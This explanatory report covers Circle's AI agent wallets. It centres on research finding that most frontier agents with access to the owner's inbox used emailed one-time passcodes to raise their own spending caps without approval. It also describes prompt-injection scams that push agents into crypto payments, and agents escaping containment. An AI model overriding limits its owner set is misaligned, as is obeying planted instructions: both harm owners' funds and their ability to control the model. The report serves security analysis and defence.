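# Circle's response to research on AI agents exceeding crypto spending limits

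## Circle's agent wallets and what the researchers reported

In late October 2026, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale University reported that AI agents could raise the spending caps on their own crypto wallets without approval from the people who had set the caps. The wallets were agent wallets from Circle, a US financial technology company. The result appeared in *I-HITL* (2026), a paper by Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues on how to guarantee that a person approves an agent's actions beforehand. Circle responded by warning owners in its documentation to keep the agent out of the inbox that receives approval codes.

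An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as email, a web browser or a wallet, so it can book a flight that a plain chatbot could only suggest. An agent wallet is a crypto wallet that an agent operates for an owner, within limits the owner sets. Those limits give the owner little protection if the agent can change them, which is why the payments press covered a fairly technical result about emailed codes.

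### Circle, USDC and the Agent Stack

Circle is best known for USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its value at one US dollar. USDC moves on blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain together, so a payment can pass from one wallet to another at any hour without a bank or card network. Stablecoin Insider, a trade site, notes in its guide to spending limits that "settled USDC does not reverse", so the sender cannot take a payment back once it settles.

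Circle (2026) announced the Agent Stack, the product line that includes the wallets, on 11 May 2026, and its developer release notes also date the launch to May (Circle, 2026). The wallets had been available for about five and a half months when Breckenridge and colleagues submitted their paper on 27 October. The Agent Stack also included a command-line tool for agents and developers to issue instructions, a marketplace where agents find services to buy, and a system for payments as small as a millionth of a dollar. Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive, described it as the company's first full suite in which "AI agents themselves are the customers, not just developers and enterprises".

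Allaire complained that existing finance was built for people, with manual sign-up and approvals that suit software badly. In a blog post the same day, Circle (2026) also listed manual approvals among the workarounds developers use when they have no wallet designed for agents. The approval step at issue here is the same kind of manual approval, which Circle kept for changes to an owner's limits and delivered by ordinary email.

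### Why an agent would hold money

Much of what agents buy is information. In the video demonstration *Circle Agent Stack Quickstart*, Tay (2026), a member of Circle's developer relations staff, put two USDC into a new wallet and asked an agent for the current price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The agent searched the marketplace, found a seller, checked that it had the funds, paid 0.001 USDC and returned the price with a receipt. On the day of the launch, the marketplace listed 537 such data feeds and functions from 42 services. Tay says a credit card would have worked poorly here because a person has to sign up for one, and that older crypto wallets also need a person to manage them.

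At a tenth of a cent per query, one dollar buys a thousand queries. Nobody is going to approve a thousand purchases one at a time, so the owner has to decide in advance how much the agent may spend. Circle presents paying per request, without a subscription, as one of the main attractions of the Agent Stack. It also suggests using the wallets to book flights, pay for subscriptions, trade tokens under rules the owner has chosen, and pay other agents. A spending cap set for price queries would be too low to book a flight.

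The market for agent payments was still small when Circle entered it. Many of these payments run over x402, a protocol for paying per web request. Citing x402's own figures, Circle reported that the protocol had handled $24.24 million in the thirty days to 29 April 2026. It also cited a figure from the data firm Artemis that 99.8% of the value was in USDC. Circle called this an early signal. The USDC share probably mattered more to Circle than the total, since Circle issues USDC.

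Evidence on the separate question of whether agents spend money well is mixed so far. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions that required buying live data. Three models completed 79 of the 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error. Nine were caught by a seller's trap at least once, most often by paying a repeat charge or accepting a quote above the list price. With the money split equally between the two kinds of work, estimated waste ranged from $21.0 in every $100 for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, to $70.8 for GPT-6 Luna. These estimates depend a good deal on the accounting, since the researchers counted a failed payment task as a total loss and marked down research answers in proportion to the points they missed. All three researchers also work for BlockRun,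 a company that agents use to buy data, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Even at the lowest estimate, an owner would want to limit how much an agent can lose through ordinary bad purchases.

BlockRun also appears in an experiment that Circle described, in which eight agents, each called Steve, paid for market data and placed bets on the prediction market Polymarket. The builders set a rule that no agent could raise its own spending cap, and they reported that none exceeded its limit. Circle was therefore already familiar with the idea that an agent might try to raise its own cap, at least as something to rule out.

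### Keys, passcodes and planted text

A crypto wallet depends on a private key, a long secret number used to sign each transfer. With an ordinary wallet, anyone who has the key can move everything in it, because the blockchain checks the signature but cannot identify who made it. Giving the key to an agent is therefore risky, since the agent may copy it into a log or paste it into the wrong window. In its blog post, Circle mentions keys written directly into a program's code as another workaround its wallets were meant to replace.

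Circle's remedy is to split the key into two shares, both of which must contribute to every signature. A method called multi-party computation produces the signature without ever assembling the whole key in one place. According to Circle's documentation, the agent never sees either share, the owner keeps custody, and Circle cannot move the funds without the owner's authorization.

This is a sound defence against a stolen or leaked key. It does much less about an agent that is authorised to use the wallet but spends too much, because that agent never needs the key. It requests a payment through the command-line tool, and the wallet signs. The limits on such an agent come from the spending policy, meaning the owner's caps and lists of permitted or blocked addresses. In its set-up guide, Stablecoin Insider also recommends a cruder safeguard, funding the wallet only with an amount the owner can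 afford to lose. Circle gives much the same advice to anyone who lets an agent trade.

When someone asks to change the limits on an agent wallet, Circle emails a one-time passcode, a short code that works only once, to the address tied to the agent's login session. The change takes effect once the code is submitted. Stablecoin Insider, in its guide to spending limits, took this to mean that "the agent cannot confirm its own raise".

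That is true if the agent cannot read the owner's email. Whoever enters an emailed passcode must have been able to see the inbox, and for most of the history of emailed codes this was decent evidence that the owner had entered it. It is weaker evidence when the owner uses a personal AI assistant, because reading email is a large part of what people want these assistants to do. In a discussion of the open-source assistant OpenClaw, Mastercard notes that the software needs permission to access emails and other documents, as well as authority to make decisions such as spending money. An owner who grants both has, quite possibly without noticing, enabled the assistant to request a higher cap and approve it.

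Mastercard worries about such assistants mainly because of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. The agent reads a web page or an email as a stream of words, and it may treat an instruction hidden there as though its owner had given it. Criminals already use this method to try to steal agents' money. SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One hid a payment scam behind technical documentation of the kind an agent reads when it connects to a service, and the other used lookalike web addresses to promote a fraudulent crypto platform.

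### The finding

With no attacker involved, nine of the ten frontier models tested raised their own spending cap in at least one run when they could access the inbox that received the approval codes.

The figure of nine counts every model that raised its cap in at least one run, whether it did so once or every time. It therefore shows that the behaviour is widespread among models, but very little about how frequent it is in any one of them. Breckenridge and colleagues write in their abstract that the models "will often autonomously raise the cap", which suggests more than an isolated accident. The result also depends on the agent having access to the owner's email and a task that the cap prevented it from finishing. It gives no reason to think that an agent without email access could do the same. But neither condition is unusual, since a cap has an effect only when it stops a task, and Mastercard's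 example suggests that email access is close to standard for a personal assistant.

The abstract refers only to "a popular agentic wallet platform", and most readers learned of the link to Circle from press coverage. The experiment is a small part of the paper, used to motivate a more general argument about human approval. That emphasis fits the group behind the paper, the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research network with members at Cornell Tech, Yale, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and several other universities. IC3 published a 155-page survey on 8 June in which two dozen or more contributors concluded that crypto tools alone do not solve the problem of trusting an AI system, according to Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone*.

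In the nine-of-ten result, the agents met a limit while working on a task and removed it of their own accord. Some of the coverage said that the researchers had "tricked" the agents, but that word better describes Zscaler's two campaigns, where somebody wrote a text to deceive a machine. An owner who believes that the agents were deceived will look for better filters on web pages and incoming mail. Even a perfect filter would not have stopped the agents from removing the limit, because the passcode emails were genuine and came from the wallet provider.

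### The coverage in November 2026

The word "trick" appeared early, in the headline of a short item that the payments trade outlet PYMNTS ran on 1 November, *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). The item took the nine-of-ten figure from a LinkedIn post by IC3. Its first sentence was more careful than the headline, saying that the models "bypassed user-set policies" to lift their caps when they had access to the emailed codes, without mentioning anyone fooling them.

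On 2 November the crypto news site theUnhashed followed with a more sober headline, *AI Agents Raised Crypto Spending Limits in Controlled Tests* (Jones, 2026). The site credits Jones with having "generated" the article and a second person with reviewing it, which may mean that software did some of the writing. The article still explained the central difficulty better than PYMNTS had, which is that an approval code may prove that somebody entered a code without proving that a human authorized the change. The researchers posted the third version of their paper the same day.

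The security trade press covered the story ten days later, when eSecurity Planet published *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* (Jungco, 2026) on 12 November. The article was billed as an account of the test results, Circle's response and the lessons for security. The headline no longer mentioned trickery, and its second half was a question about what had gone wrong.

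## How Circle's spending limits work

The agents in the tests raised the spending cap before making payments that would have exceeded it. Circle checks payments and changes to the limits differently, and its check on payments is much stronger.

### From the agent's command to the blockchain

An agent pays by running a command in Circle CLI, the Agent Stack's command-line tool. The command works only during a login session, which lasts 28 days according to Circle's list of wallet operations. During a session, the agent can make payments within the limits without anyone having to confirm them.

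Circle compares each request with the owner's spending policy and, according to its policy page, "rejects requests that exceed a limit or violate an address rule". This makes Circle the enforcement point. The language model plays no part in the check; as Stablecoin Insider puts it, "the model is not the policy engine". An owner can also tell the model to spend no more than 20 USDC a day, but a model may lose track of an instruction or find a reason to set it aside. Circle would still reject any request that broke the owner's policy.

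Circle is not quite consistent about where the check happens. One of the instruction files it writes for agents to load before a task, skills.sh's *agent-wallet-policy* (2026), describes caps "that the CLI enforces on every payment and transfer". The command-line tool (CLI) runs on the agent's side, so an agent with enough control over the computer could alter or avoid a check that ran only there. The policy page is more convincing, because the agent has neither share of the wallet's key. It cannot sign a transfer alone and send it straight to the blockchain, so it has to go through Circle.

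Circle also screens every transfer before submitting it to the blockchain and blocks any that involve a sanctioned party, according to its overview of the wallets. This legal check does little to stop an agent from overspending, because a transfer of the whole balance to a lawful shop would pass.

The blockchain can reject a transfer if the signature is invalid or the wallet holds too little, but it does not enforce the owner's spending caps. If Circle lets through a payment that exceeds a cap, the transfer will fail only if the wallet doesn't hold enough to cover it.

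For very small purchases, the agent first deposits USDC into a balance at Gateway, another Circle service, and then signs a payment authorization for each purchase. According to Circle's *Agent nanopayments*, Gateway settles many of these authorizations in a single blockchain transaction, because a separate transaction for each would cost more than the purchase. The minimum deposit is 0.5 USDC, enough for 500 of the price queries in Tay's demonstration. A direct deposit that needs a new token approval uses up part of the owner's cap before the agent has bought anything.

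When an agent pays for a service, its command can also include a maximum amount. Circle describes this setting as a spending cap to avoid unexpected charges and gives 0.01 USDC as an example. The cap helps when a seller quotes more than the agent expected. But the agent sets the amount itself, so the cap does not replace the owner's policy.

### The four caps

Circle requires every transfer limit to include four caps: per transaction, daily, weekly and monthly. No cap may be higher than the next one in that list. A per-transaction cap of 50 USDC would be pointless with a daily cap of 20 USDC, since the daily cap would block any payment above 20 USDC.

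The daily, weekly and monthly caps use rolling windows, according to Circle's command reference. The daily cap therefore covers the preceding 24 hours. If it reset at midnight instead, an agent could spend the full amount at 23:59 and again two minutes later.

Owners who set no limits get a default of 100 USDC a month, a sensible precaution that protects people who never look at the settings. Circle states the default only as a monthly total, so owners who want to be sure of a lower daily or per-transaction cap need to set one. Owners can also set much higher limits. In October, the example on Circle's policy page allowed 100 USDC per transaction, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. That monthly limit is fifty times the default.

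Circle lists nine blockchains that support agent wallets: Arbitrum, Arc, Avalanche, Base, Ethereum, Monad, Optimism, Polygon PoS and Unichain. A global limit applies to all of them, and an owner can also set a separate limit for any one. If both exist, the stricter value applies for each cap, so the daily cap may come from one limit and the weekly cap from the other.

If an owner sets neither a global limit nor a limit for a particular blockchain, the default applies on that blockchain. Someone who caps Arc at 10 USDC a month and sets nothing else may not realize that the wallet can still move up to 100 USDC a month on Base. A global limit avoids this problem, and Circle recommends starting with one. Stablecoin Insider's guide says that a cap for Base also binds the same wallet on Arbitrum, but it seems to confuse the cap with the spending total. According to Circle's current documentation,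 spending is counted across all nine blockchains together, but the cap that applies to the total can differ from one blockchain to another.

### What counts as spending

A wallet can lose funds through a token approval as well as a transfer. An approval gives a contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) permission to withdraw up to a stated amount from the wallet later. Many blockchain applications use approvals, and swapping one token for another or moving USDC between blockchains usually begins with one.

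Once an agent has approved a spender, the spender can collect the money at any time outside Circle, as Circle explains in its guide to executing contracts. Circle therefore counts the full approved amount against the caps at the moment of approval. An agent that approves 50 USDC and swaps only 5 has used up 50 USDC of its cap. This may annoy an owner whose agent runs out of budget early, but counting only the 5 USDC would be worse, because the contract could still withdraw the other 45.

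The caps count USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin. The wallets can also hold ether and many other tokens, and approvals for those do not count toward the transfer limits. A cap in USDC may therefore not protect an owner who keeps most of the wallet's value in ether.

### Lists of addresses

Caps control how much an agent can pay, and address lists control where the money can go. An owner can set these lists for recipients or for contracts. An allowlist names the only addresses the wallet may pay or call, while a blocklist names the ones it may not. Stablecoin Insider prefers allowlists for recipients because prompt injection can supply an address nobody has seen before.

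Recipient rules apply to whoever receives a transfer and to the spender named in a USDC or EURC approval. Contract rules apply only to the contract the agent calls. This leaves a gap, because the agent approves a USDC spender by calling the USDC contract. If the owner has put that contract on the allowlist, which most swaps and many deposits require, the agent can approve any spender unless a recipient rule prevents it. Leaving the USDC contract off the allowlist closes the gap but also blocks swaps and deposits that need a new approval. Plain transfers still work.

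Each address list applies to only one blockchain. Circle recommends a contract allowlist on every blockchain the agent uses, so an owner whose agent uses four blockchains has four lists to write and maintain.

### Where the limits do not apply

Spending policies work only on mainnets, the live blockchains where tokens have real value. Stablecoin Insider points out that a testnet, a practice version with worthless tokens, will not block a transfer over the limit. Developers who test on a testnet first will therefore not see the caps operate until they use real money.

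The policies also cover only requests that go through Circle. If an agent approved a contract last month, lowering the cap today does not cancel the approval, and the contract can still withdraw tokens under it. The command-line tool can also import an ordinary wallet from its private key. According to the command reference, these "local wallets bypass Circle's compliance and safety controls". They have no caps or sanctions screening, even though the agent operates them through the same tool.

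Even within this scope, Circle does not promise that the caps will always hold. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) lists network conditions, software errors and race conditions as possible causes of failure. In a race condition, two requests arrive so close together that the system checks both against the same remaining budget and approves both, although there was room for only one. Circle also warns that a limit may be unenforceable when the amount is unknown at authorization, and that it may instead notify the owner, possibly by email, after the transaction has started or finished. It is unclear how often any of this happens, and terms of use tend to list even unlikely failures. For a plain transfer of a known amount in USDC, the caps seem to be a real barrier to overspending.

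### A wallet with 500 USDC

If an owner sets both a global spending limit and a limit for Arc, Circle's own blockchain, the stricter value for each setting applies on Arc.

| Cap (USDC) | Global limit | Arc limit | Effective cap on Arc |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Per transaction | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Daily | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Weekly | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Monthly | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Neither limit is stricter throughout. The global limit supplies the daily cap and the Arc limit supplies the other three.

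While these caps are in place, the owner risks at most 80 USDC a month on capped transfers. The smaller caps also slow any loss. An agent spending as fast as possible would need forty payments of 2 USDC to reach 80. It would hit the weekly cap on the second day and have to wait for the weekly window to move forward, so the fortieth payment could come no sooner than eight days after the first. Emptying the wallet would take at least six months, so an owner who checks the account weekly would have plenty of time to notice.

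Moving the money to another blockchain first would not help the agent much, because Circle counts the approval for that move against the Arc caps. If the owner had spread the 500 USDC over several blockchains from the start, the global cap would limit total spending to 100 a month.

These calculations assume that the four caps stay where the owner set them. If the agent can raise them, the full 500 USDC could leave in a single payment, and the owner would have minutes instead of months to notice. However carefully the owner chose the caps, their protection depends on the procedure for changing them.

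### How an owner changes a limit

Anyone with an open session can view the limits without a code, but setting or removing a limit, or adding an address rule, requires a passcode sent by email. Circle calls this a second passcode because the owner has already used one to log in. Both arrive in the same inbox, so the second proves little that the first did not. Circle warns about the inbox because anyone who can read one passcode there can read the other.

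To replace a limit, the owner has to remove the old rule and then create the new one, and Circle asks for a passcode each time. Removing the rules for a blockchain can also delete its address lists, so the command reference advises owners to write the rules down first and check them again before the agent resumes spending. The extra passcode makes the change more tedious for an honest owner but doesn't really hinder an agent that can read the inbox. The address lists are no safer than the caps, since the same kind of passcode removes them.

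Circle asks for the same confirmation whether an owner raises or lowers the limit. Cutting a monthly cap from 100 USDC to 20 involves the same procedure as raising it from 100 to 5,000, although only the increase puts more money at risk.

Circle describes the command-line tool as the "control plane" of the Agent Stack, from which developers both define policies and trigger transactions. An agent that can use the tool to make payments can therefore also use it to request a higher spending cap, and lacks only the passcode needed to approve the change.

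Circle clearly intended a person to supply the one-time passcode (OTP). Its instruction file for agents specifies a "human OTP, run in user's own terminal". But that is an instruction to the model, and the reason for having Circle check payments was to avoid relying on such instructions. Circle also states in its terms of use that it cannot verify whether the owner authorized a request that arrives with valid credentials.

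Circle revised the limits during the autumn. On 24 October 2026, three days before the researchers submitted their paper, its policy page described caps on USDC transfers for a single blockchain, with no mention of global limits, EURC or approvals. By 1 December the page covered all three. These changes are useful to owners whose agents work on several blockchains or often use contracts. The 1 December page still stated that Circle would confirm each policy change with an emailed passcode.

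## Circle's answer: keep the agent out of the owner's inbox

On 22 September 2026, five weeks before submitting their paper, Breckenridge and colleagues told Circle that agents could use the passcodes it emails to raise their own spending limits. Circle acknowledged the report. The researchers say Circle then added a warning to its documentation, the only change they attribute to the disclosure.

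The warning was on Circle's login page by 23 October and in its quickstart guide by 25 October. It begins, "Never give an AI agent unrestricted access to your email account." Circle explains that it sends a passcode to the owner's login address, so anyone who can read that inbox can log in to the wallet and do anything the owner can, including change the spending policy. It asks owners to enter the code themselves.

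If owners follow this advice, a passcode is again decent evidence that a person approved the change, but the wallet works as it did before for owners who don't.

### From a description to a warning

On 11 May, the day it launched the Agent Stack, Circle told owners on its login page that an agent with access to their inbox "can authenticate on your behalf and perform all wallet operations". The same text was still in Circle's quickstart guide on 20 June. So Circle already knew that an agent could get hold of a passcode. The researchers added evidence that agents would use one to lift a cap without being asked.

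The older text was accurate but easy to misread. It first said that an agent needs access to the owner's login email before it can operate the wallet. A developer in a hurry could take that for a set-up requirement and connect the inbox. The next sentence suggested otherwise, saying that only the owner receives the code by default. The passage didn't describe inbox access as a danger, and "on your behalf" made it sound like a convenience.

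| Login page | May 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent access to the inbox | Allows the agent to log in for the owner | Owners should never give it without restriction |
| Changes to the spending policy | Covered only by "all wallet operations" | Mentioned explicitly |
| Who enters the code | The owner by default, or an agent with inbox access | The owner |
| Length of a session | 7 days | 28 days |
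| Separate login for scripts and agents | Available | Available |

At least one outside reader had spotted the problem before the researchers reported it. By 22 August, Stablecoin Insider's *How to Set Spend Limits for an AI Agent USDC Wallet* (2026) warned owners that if an agent can read the inbox, "the OTP is no longer a control". But that warning was in an answer near the end, where fewer people would have read it than the opening summary, which assured readers that an agent cannot confirm an increase to its own limit.

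### Whether the disclosure prompted the warning

Breckenridge and colleagues write that Circle added the warning to its documentation because of their disclosure. Circle does not seem to have explained the change, so the main way to check this claim is to compare the dates of the disclosure and the change.

A search listing dates the login page, with the new wording, to 10 July, more than two months before the disclosure. This appears to contradict the researchers, but such dates are unreliable because a listing can keep an old date after the page has changed. For example, the listed date for Circle's wallet *Release notes* (2026) is 5 July, but the notes include an entry for 16 September.

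Stablecoin Insider's *How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access to USDC* (2026), online by 27 August, offers a better clue. It attributes the older wording and seven-day sessions to Circle's login page, along with a detail missing from the May version, that the computer's secure keychain stores the session secrets. The writer therefore probably read a later version, which still had no warning.

This puts the change between late August and 23 October. The disclosure came about halfway through that period. The researchers' account is probably right, although a trade site's paraphrase is weak evidence for the earlier date.

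### Longer sessions

Over roughly the same period, Circle extended login sessions from 7 days to 28. An agent in constant use now needs a person to supply a login code about 13 times a year, down from 52. Circle does not seem to have explained this change either.

Longer sessions may help owners follow the warning. An owner who has to fetch a code every week will eventually be tempted to let the agent do it, and fetching one every four weeks is less of a nuisance. But a longer session also gives the agent more time to spend money after the owner makes a mistake. Suppose that on the second day of a four-week session, an owner notices that the agent can read the inbox and disconnects it from email. The agent can no longer raise its caps, because each change needs a new passcode. But it can keep spending up to the current caps, which it may already have raised, for another 26 days.

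According to Circle's command reference, the logout command deletes the credentials on the computer where it is run but "doesn't revoke the session or tokens with Circle". If the agent also runs on a server, the server stays logged in. Credentials that someone had copied elsewhere would presumably keep working until the session expired.

Stablecoin Insider advises owners in this position to tighten the limits first, then log out on every machine that has run the command-line tool, and then move the remaining USDC to an address that a person controls. It also warns against resetting the limits in an emergency, because a reset restores the default, which may be higher than the owner's own cap.

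That warning is awkward to follow now that Circle requires a reset before an owner can replace a limit. An owner with only a global limit can avoid the reset by adding a stricter limit for each blockchain where the wallet holds money, since the stricter value applies. If the caps allow it, moving the money out is even safer, because a session cannot spend from an empty wallet.

The login for scripts and agents also remains, on the same page as the warning. One command requests the passcode and another submits it within ten minutes, which is useful when an agent runs on a machine with nobody at the keyboard. The owner can follow the warning by fetching the code and passing it to the agent, but the login works equally well if the agent fetches the code itself.

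### Circle's public statements

Circle does not appear to have commented publicly on the finding apart from the warning, or to have announced any change to how owners approve new limits. The September entry in its developer release notes covers a service that helps sellers accept USDC and does not mention passcodes.

On 4 November, eight days after the researchers submitted their paper, Circle published an explainer on the wider subject of agentic commerce, its term for purchases that authorised software makes within preset rules. NewsBTC's *Circle Makes the Case for AI Agent Payments* (2026) reports that Circle sees stablecoins as a useful way for agents to buy software, pay for services and settle transactions.

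NewsBTC treats delegated authority as the central problem. A business has to specify which agent may spend, how much, with what kinds of supplier and for how long. It also needs a record of the instruction behind each payment and a way to withdraw permission. The article doesn't clearly separate its own analysis from Circle's, so it is hard to tell how much of this list comes from Circle.

Circle was also working on a stronger form of approval, intended to reassure merchants that a purchase was authorised. EconoTimes' *Circle and Proof Plan USDC Checkout With Buyer Approval for AI Agents* (2026) reported on 20 October that Circle and a company called Proof planned to demonstrate a new checkout at Money20/20, a payments conference in Las Vegas. Before an agent paid in USDC, the merchant would receive evidence of the buyer's identity and the buyer's signed approval of the order. This approval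 would not stop an agent from changing the caps on its wallet.

### The case for Circle's answer

Circle has given one reason to trust an emailed code, in the older version of its login page: "By default, only you receive the OTP." The rest of the case is a reasonable inference from how the product works.

By default, an agent wallet does not come with access to anyone's email. Somebody has to connect the inbox, usually for reasons unrelated to Circle, such as sorting mail or arranging meetings. The weakness appears only when the same agent has both the wallet and the inbox. Circle cannot tell when that happens, because it receives a request and a code and cannot see the agent's other tools. The owner is much better placed to know, and can usually remove the weakness in a few minutes by disconnecting the wallet or the inbox.

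The warning also had the advantage of speed. Circle could publish it within days of deciding to, and owners could act on it immediately with the software they already had. A new approval method would take longer because Circle would have to build and test it, move existing owners over to it, and decide what happens when one of them loses a phone. Until a replacement is ready, the warning protects anyone who follows it, so publishing it was better than staying silent.

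Keeping agents out of email would be sound advice even if Circle replaced its passcodes. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that many services use emailed codes for password resets and account recovery. An agent with full access to an inbox may therefore be able to get into the owner's shopping accounts, cloud storage and other accounts that use the same address. A better approval step at Circle would protect the wallet but not those accounts, which is probably the best argument for the advice.

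A weaker argument against a heavier procedure is that it would be out of proportion to the money at stake. Someone who keeps 20 USDC in a wallet to buy price data may not want to enrol a second device to protect it. But Circle uses the same passcode whatever the wallet holds, and the sums can be much larger. In May, the example in Circle's spending-policy *Skill*, an instruction file for agents, allowed 1,000 USDC per transaction and 50,000 a month.

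### How an owner can comply

The simplest way to follow the warning is to log in to the wallet with an email address the agent cannot read, such as one opened just for the wallet. The agent can still sort the owner's main inbox and pay the invoices that arrive there. The owner needs to open the second mailbox about once every four weeks and whenever a limit changes.

The two mailboxes have to be fully separate. If the new one forwards to the main inbox, the agent will see the codes there. If password resets for the new mailbox go to the main inbox, the agent could use one to get in. The new mailbox also adds very little protection if the owner stays signed in to it in a browser the agent uses.

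The change takes more work for a wallet that already holds money. Circle's command reference lists no command for moving a wallet to a different email address, so the owner would probably have to log in under the new address, which creates a new set of wallets, and transfer the balance. The old caps apply to that transfer. With 500 USDC in the wallet and a cap of 100 a month, moving everything would take about four months unless the owner first raised the cap, using a code sent to the old inbox. The owner would be wise to disconnect the agent from that inbox before requesting the code.

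An owner can also give the agent its own mailbox. Nylas, which provides email connections for developers, distinguishes between delegating access to a user's existing mailbox and giving the agent a dedicated account. A dedicated account suits an agent with a narrow job, because suppliers can send invoices straight to it and the owner's passcodes never arrive there. It is less useful to an owner who wants the agent to work through the mail they already receive.

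Narrower permissions on the existing inbox are the least disruptive option, but many of them would not help. EmailEngine's *MCP Access Control* describes the permissions in one product that connects agents to mailboxes. By default, an agent has no access to mail. The read-only setting lets it list, search and read messages but not send, delete or change them. This prevents the agent from sending embarrassing emails but not from using a passcode, which it only has to read.

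Circle's phrase "unrestricted access" is unfortunate because an owner who has given the agent read-only access may think that this satisfies the warning. Circle goes on to explain that anyone who can *read* the inbox can use the code, but an owner who stops after the first sentence will miss this. A useful restriction would have to keep the agent from reading Circle's messages at all, so moving them to another folder doesn't help if the agent can open that folder too.

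### What Circle tells the agents

In May, Circle's instruction files for agents, known as skills, disagreed about who should handle a passcode.

The spending-policy file on Circle's own site told the agent to start the change, ask the owner for the emailed code and enter it. Circle's installable version of the policy skill instead told the agent "never to handle, store, or request" passcodes, according to an audit dated 11 May in the skills directory skills.sh. The agent was to give the owner a command to run in their own terminal.

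The stricter version is better because it keeps the code away from the agent and lets the owner see the new limits in the command they type. If the owner passes a code to the agent instead, they have to trust that the agent requested the limits it described. The file on Circle's site addressed this by instructing the agent always to confirm the values with the user first, but that only helps if the agent follows the instruction.

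Both sets of instructions involved the agent in logging in. Circle's *Skill* for login told the agent to ask the owner for the code, submit it, and never store, log or display it beyond its immediate use. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *use-agent-wallet* (2026), an audit of the installable login skill, notes that the skill receives the owner's email address and passcode. Being less strict about logins makes some sense, since a login lets the agent spend only within the existing caps. But Circle's newer advice to owners, "Enter the OTP code yourself", makes no exception for logins, and the May login instructions do not fit it well.

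Circle did not tell the agent to stay out of the inbox in any of the three May files on its site (for set-up, login and spending policies). It was much firmer about consent to its own terms of use. The set-up *Skill* forbade the agent to accept the terms for the owner and required it to show the actual links and to ask again if the owner was silent or replied with an "ok" that did not refer to the terms. A similar rule against collecting passcodes from email would have taken a line or two, and might well have stopped some agents that were simply taking the next step towards finishing a task without aiming to break a rule.

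It would still have been only an instruction, and Circle has argued against relying on those. *Building Secure AI Tools for Blockchain*, a Circle post, describes prompting a model to double-check with the user as the naive approach. It recommends that developers build secure systems "by design, not by prompt", using tools that check an operation automatically. Circle's payment caps meet that standard, but for changes to the caps, Circle relies on the agent to follow its instructions and on the owner to follow the warning.

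### The burden on the owner

Breckenridge and colleagues call the warning "a sensible mitigation" and agree that owners should not give one agent both the wallet and the inbox. But they object that it leaves owners to maintain a separation that Circle could enforce. They expect some people to connect both anyway because it is convenient. They add that disconnecting an email tool may not be enough, since an agent might find saved credentials or use a browser that is already signed in. They therefore recommend an additional approval method that does not depend on the inbox.

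Owners can also miss the warning. Circle put it on the login page and in the quickstart guide, but its policy page, where owners learn how to set limits, did not include it on 24 October or 1 December. Above the warning, the quickstart guide also has a line of text that owners can paste into an agent to have it do the set-up. Owners who do this don't need to read further. The agent then loads Circle's set-up file, which had no warning about the inbox in May. Unless Circle has since added one, the people who rely most on their agents are the least likely to see the advice.

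In Circle's defence, every approval method requires some precaution from the owner. Someone who confirms changes on a phone has to keep the agent off that phone. Opening a second mailbox is easier and only has to be done once. Many early users are developers, who can reasonably be expected to read a warning at the top of a login page. Circle can also fairly say that an owner who gives software full access to their email has taken a risk that no wallet company can remove. Whether the warning makes that owner legally responsible for a loss is a separate question.

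These are good reasons to give the advice, but they do not make it a reliable control. If an owner mistakenly leaves the agent with access to the inbox, the wallet still works normally, the codes still arrive, and neither Circle nor the owner has any sign that the agent can read them. The first sign may be a changed cap or a missing balance. By contrast, Circle refuses a payment above the cap whether or not the owner has read the documentation.

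The argument from speed also weakens with time. The ten weeks between the disclosure and 1 December are not long to redesign an approval step in a financial product, and Circle may be working on an unannounced redesign. Circle did add the global cap in that time, but an agent that can read the right inbox can still remove it.

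## The case for the wallet provider enforcing approval itself

In the earlier example, a wallet holds 500 USDC and has caps of 2 USDC per transaction, 20 a day, 40 a week and 80 a month. Suppose the agent asks Circle to raise all four caps to 500.

Breckenridge and colleagues want the provider to ask for approval somewhere the agent cannot reach, so that the wallet's safety no longer depends on how the owner set up their email. The usual way to do this is separate-device approval, where the owner sees the change and confirms it on a phone or other device that the agent cannot operate.

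The researchers prove that a trusted device, or an equivalent such as a bank branch, is necessary if the agent controls the owner's computer. Everything the owner sends to the provider passes through that computer, where the agent can read, alter or imitate messages, so the provider cannot tell the owner from the agent. Assuming this much control is harsh, since most agents do not control the whole computer. The researchers defend the assumption by pointing to agents that have escaped from the restricted environments built to contain them. Circle's passcodes fail under a much milder assumption, because the agent needs only access to the inbox.

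The illustration for Jungco's eSecurity Planet article shows a laptop with a wallet's spending-limit warning next to an email about a verification code for changing the limit. An agent working on that laptop could see both, an arrangement the researchers want to end.

### What owners do with permissions

With separate-device approval, Circle would not need to know which other tools an agent has. Its inability to see them was the strongest argument for leaving approval to owners. The agent could have access to the owner's inbox, calendar and browser, and the request for 500 USDC would still wait for someone to approve it on the phone.

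Owners also can't be relied on to keep an agent's permissions narrow. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026), Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, describes people who open up permissions to solve a specific problem and "then forget to go back and lock those permissions down". Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts how Meta's director of AI safety connected the assistant OpenClaw to her inbox, and it began deleting her email in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. This is only one story, but if someone in that job gives an agent that much access, many of Circle's customers will too.

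A case from software development shows how much a provider's defaults matter. According to ITPro, the security company OX Security found that the default settings of Cursor, an AI coding tool, let ordinary team members raise the team's spending limit above $1 million or remove it altogether. OX Security expected most teams to assume that only administrators could do this, partly because Cursor's documentation mentioned that "admins can increase the limit". That case involved employees, and no agent had to find a passcode, but Circle's customers could easily make a similar assumption that only they can use a code addressed to them.

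### Holding a code and agreeing to a change

When Circle accepts a passcode, it learns that whoever submitted the code had access to it. Circle can conclude that the owner agreed to a cap of 500 USDC only if it assumes that nobody else can read the owner's inbox and that the owner knew what the code was for.

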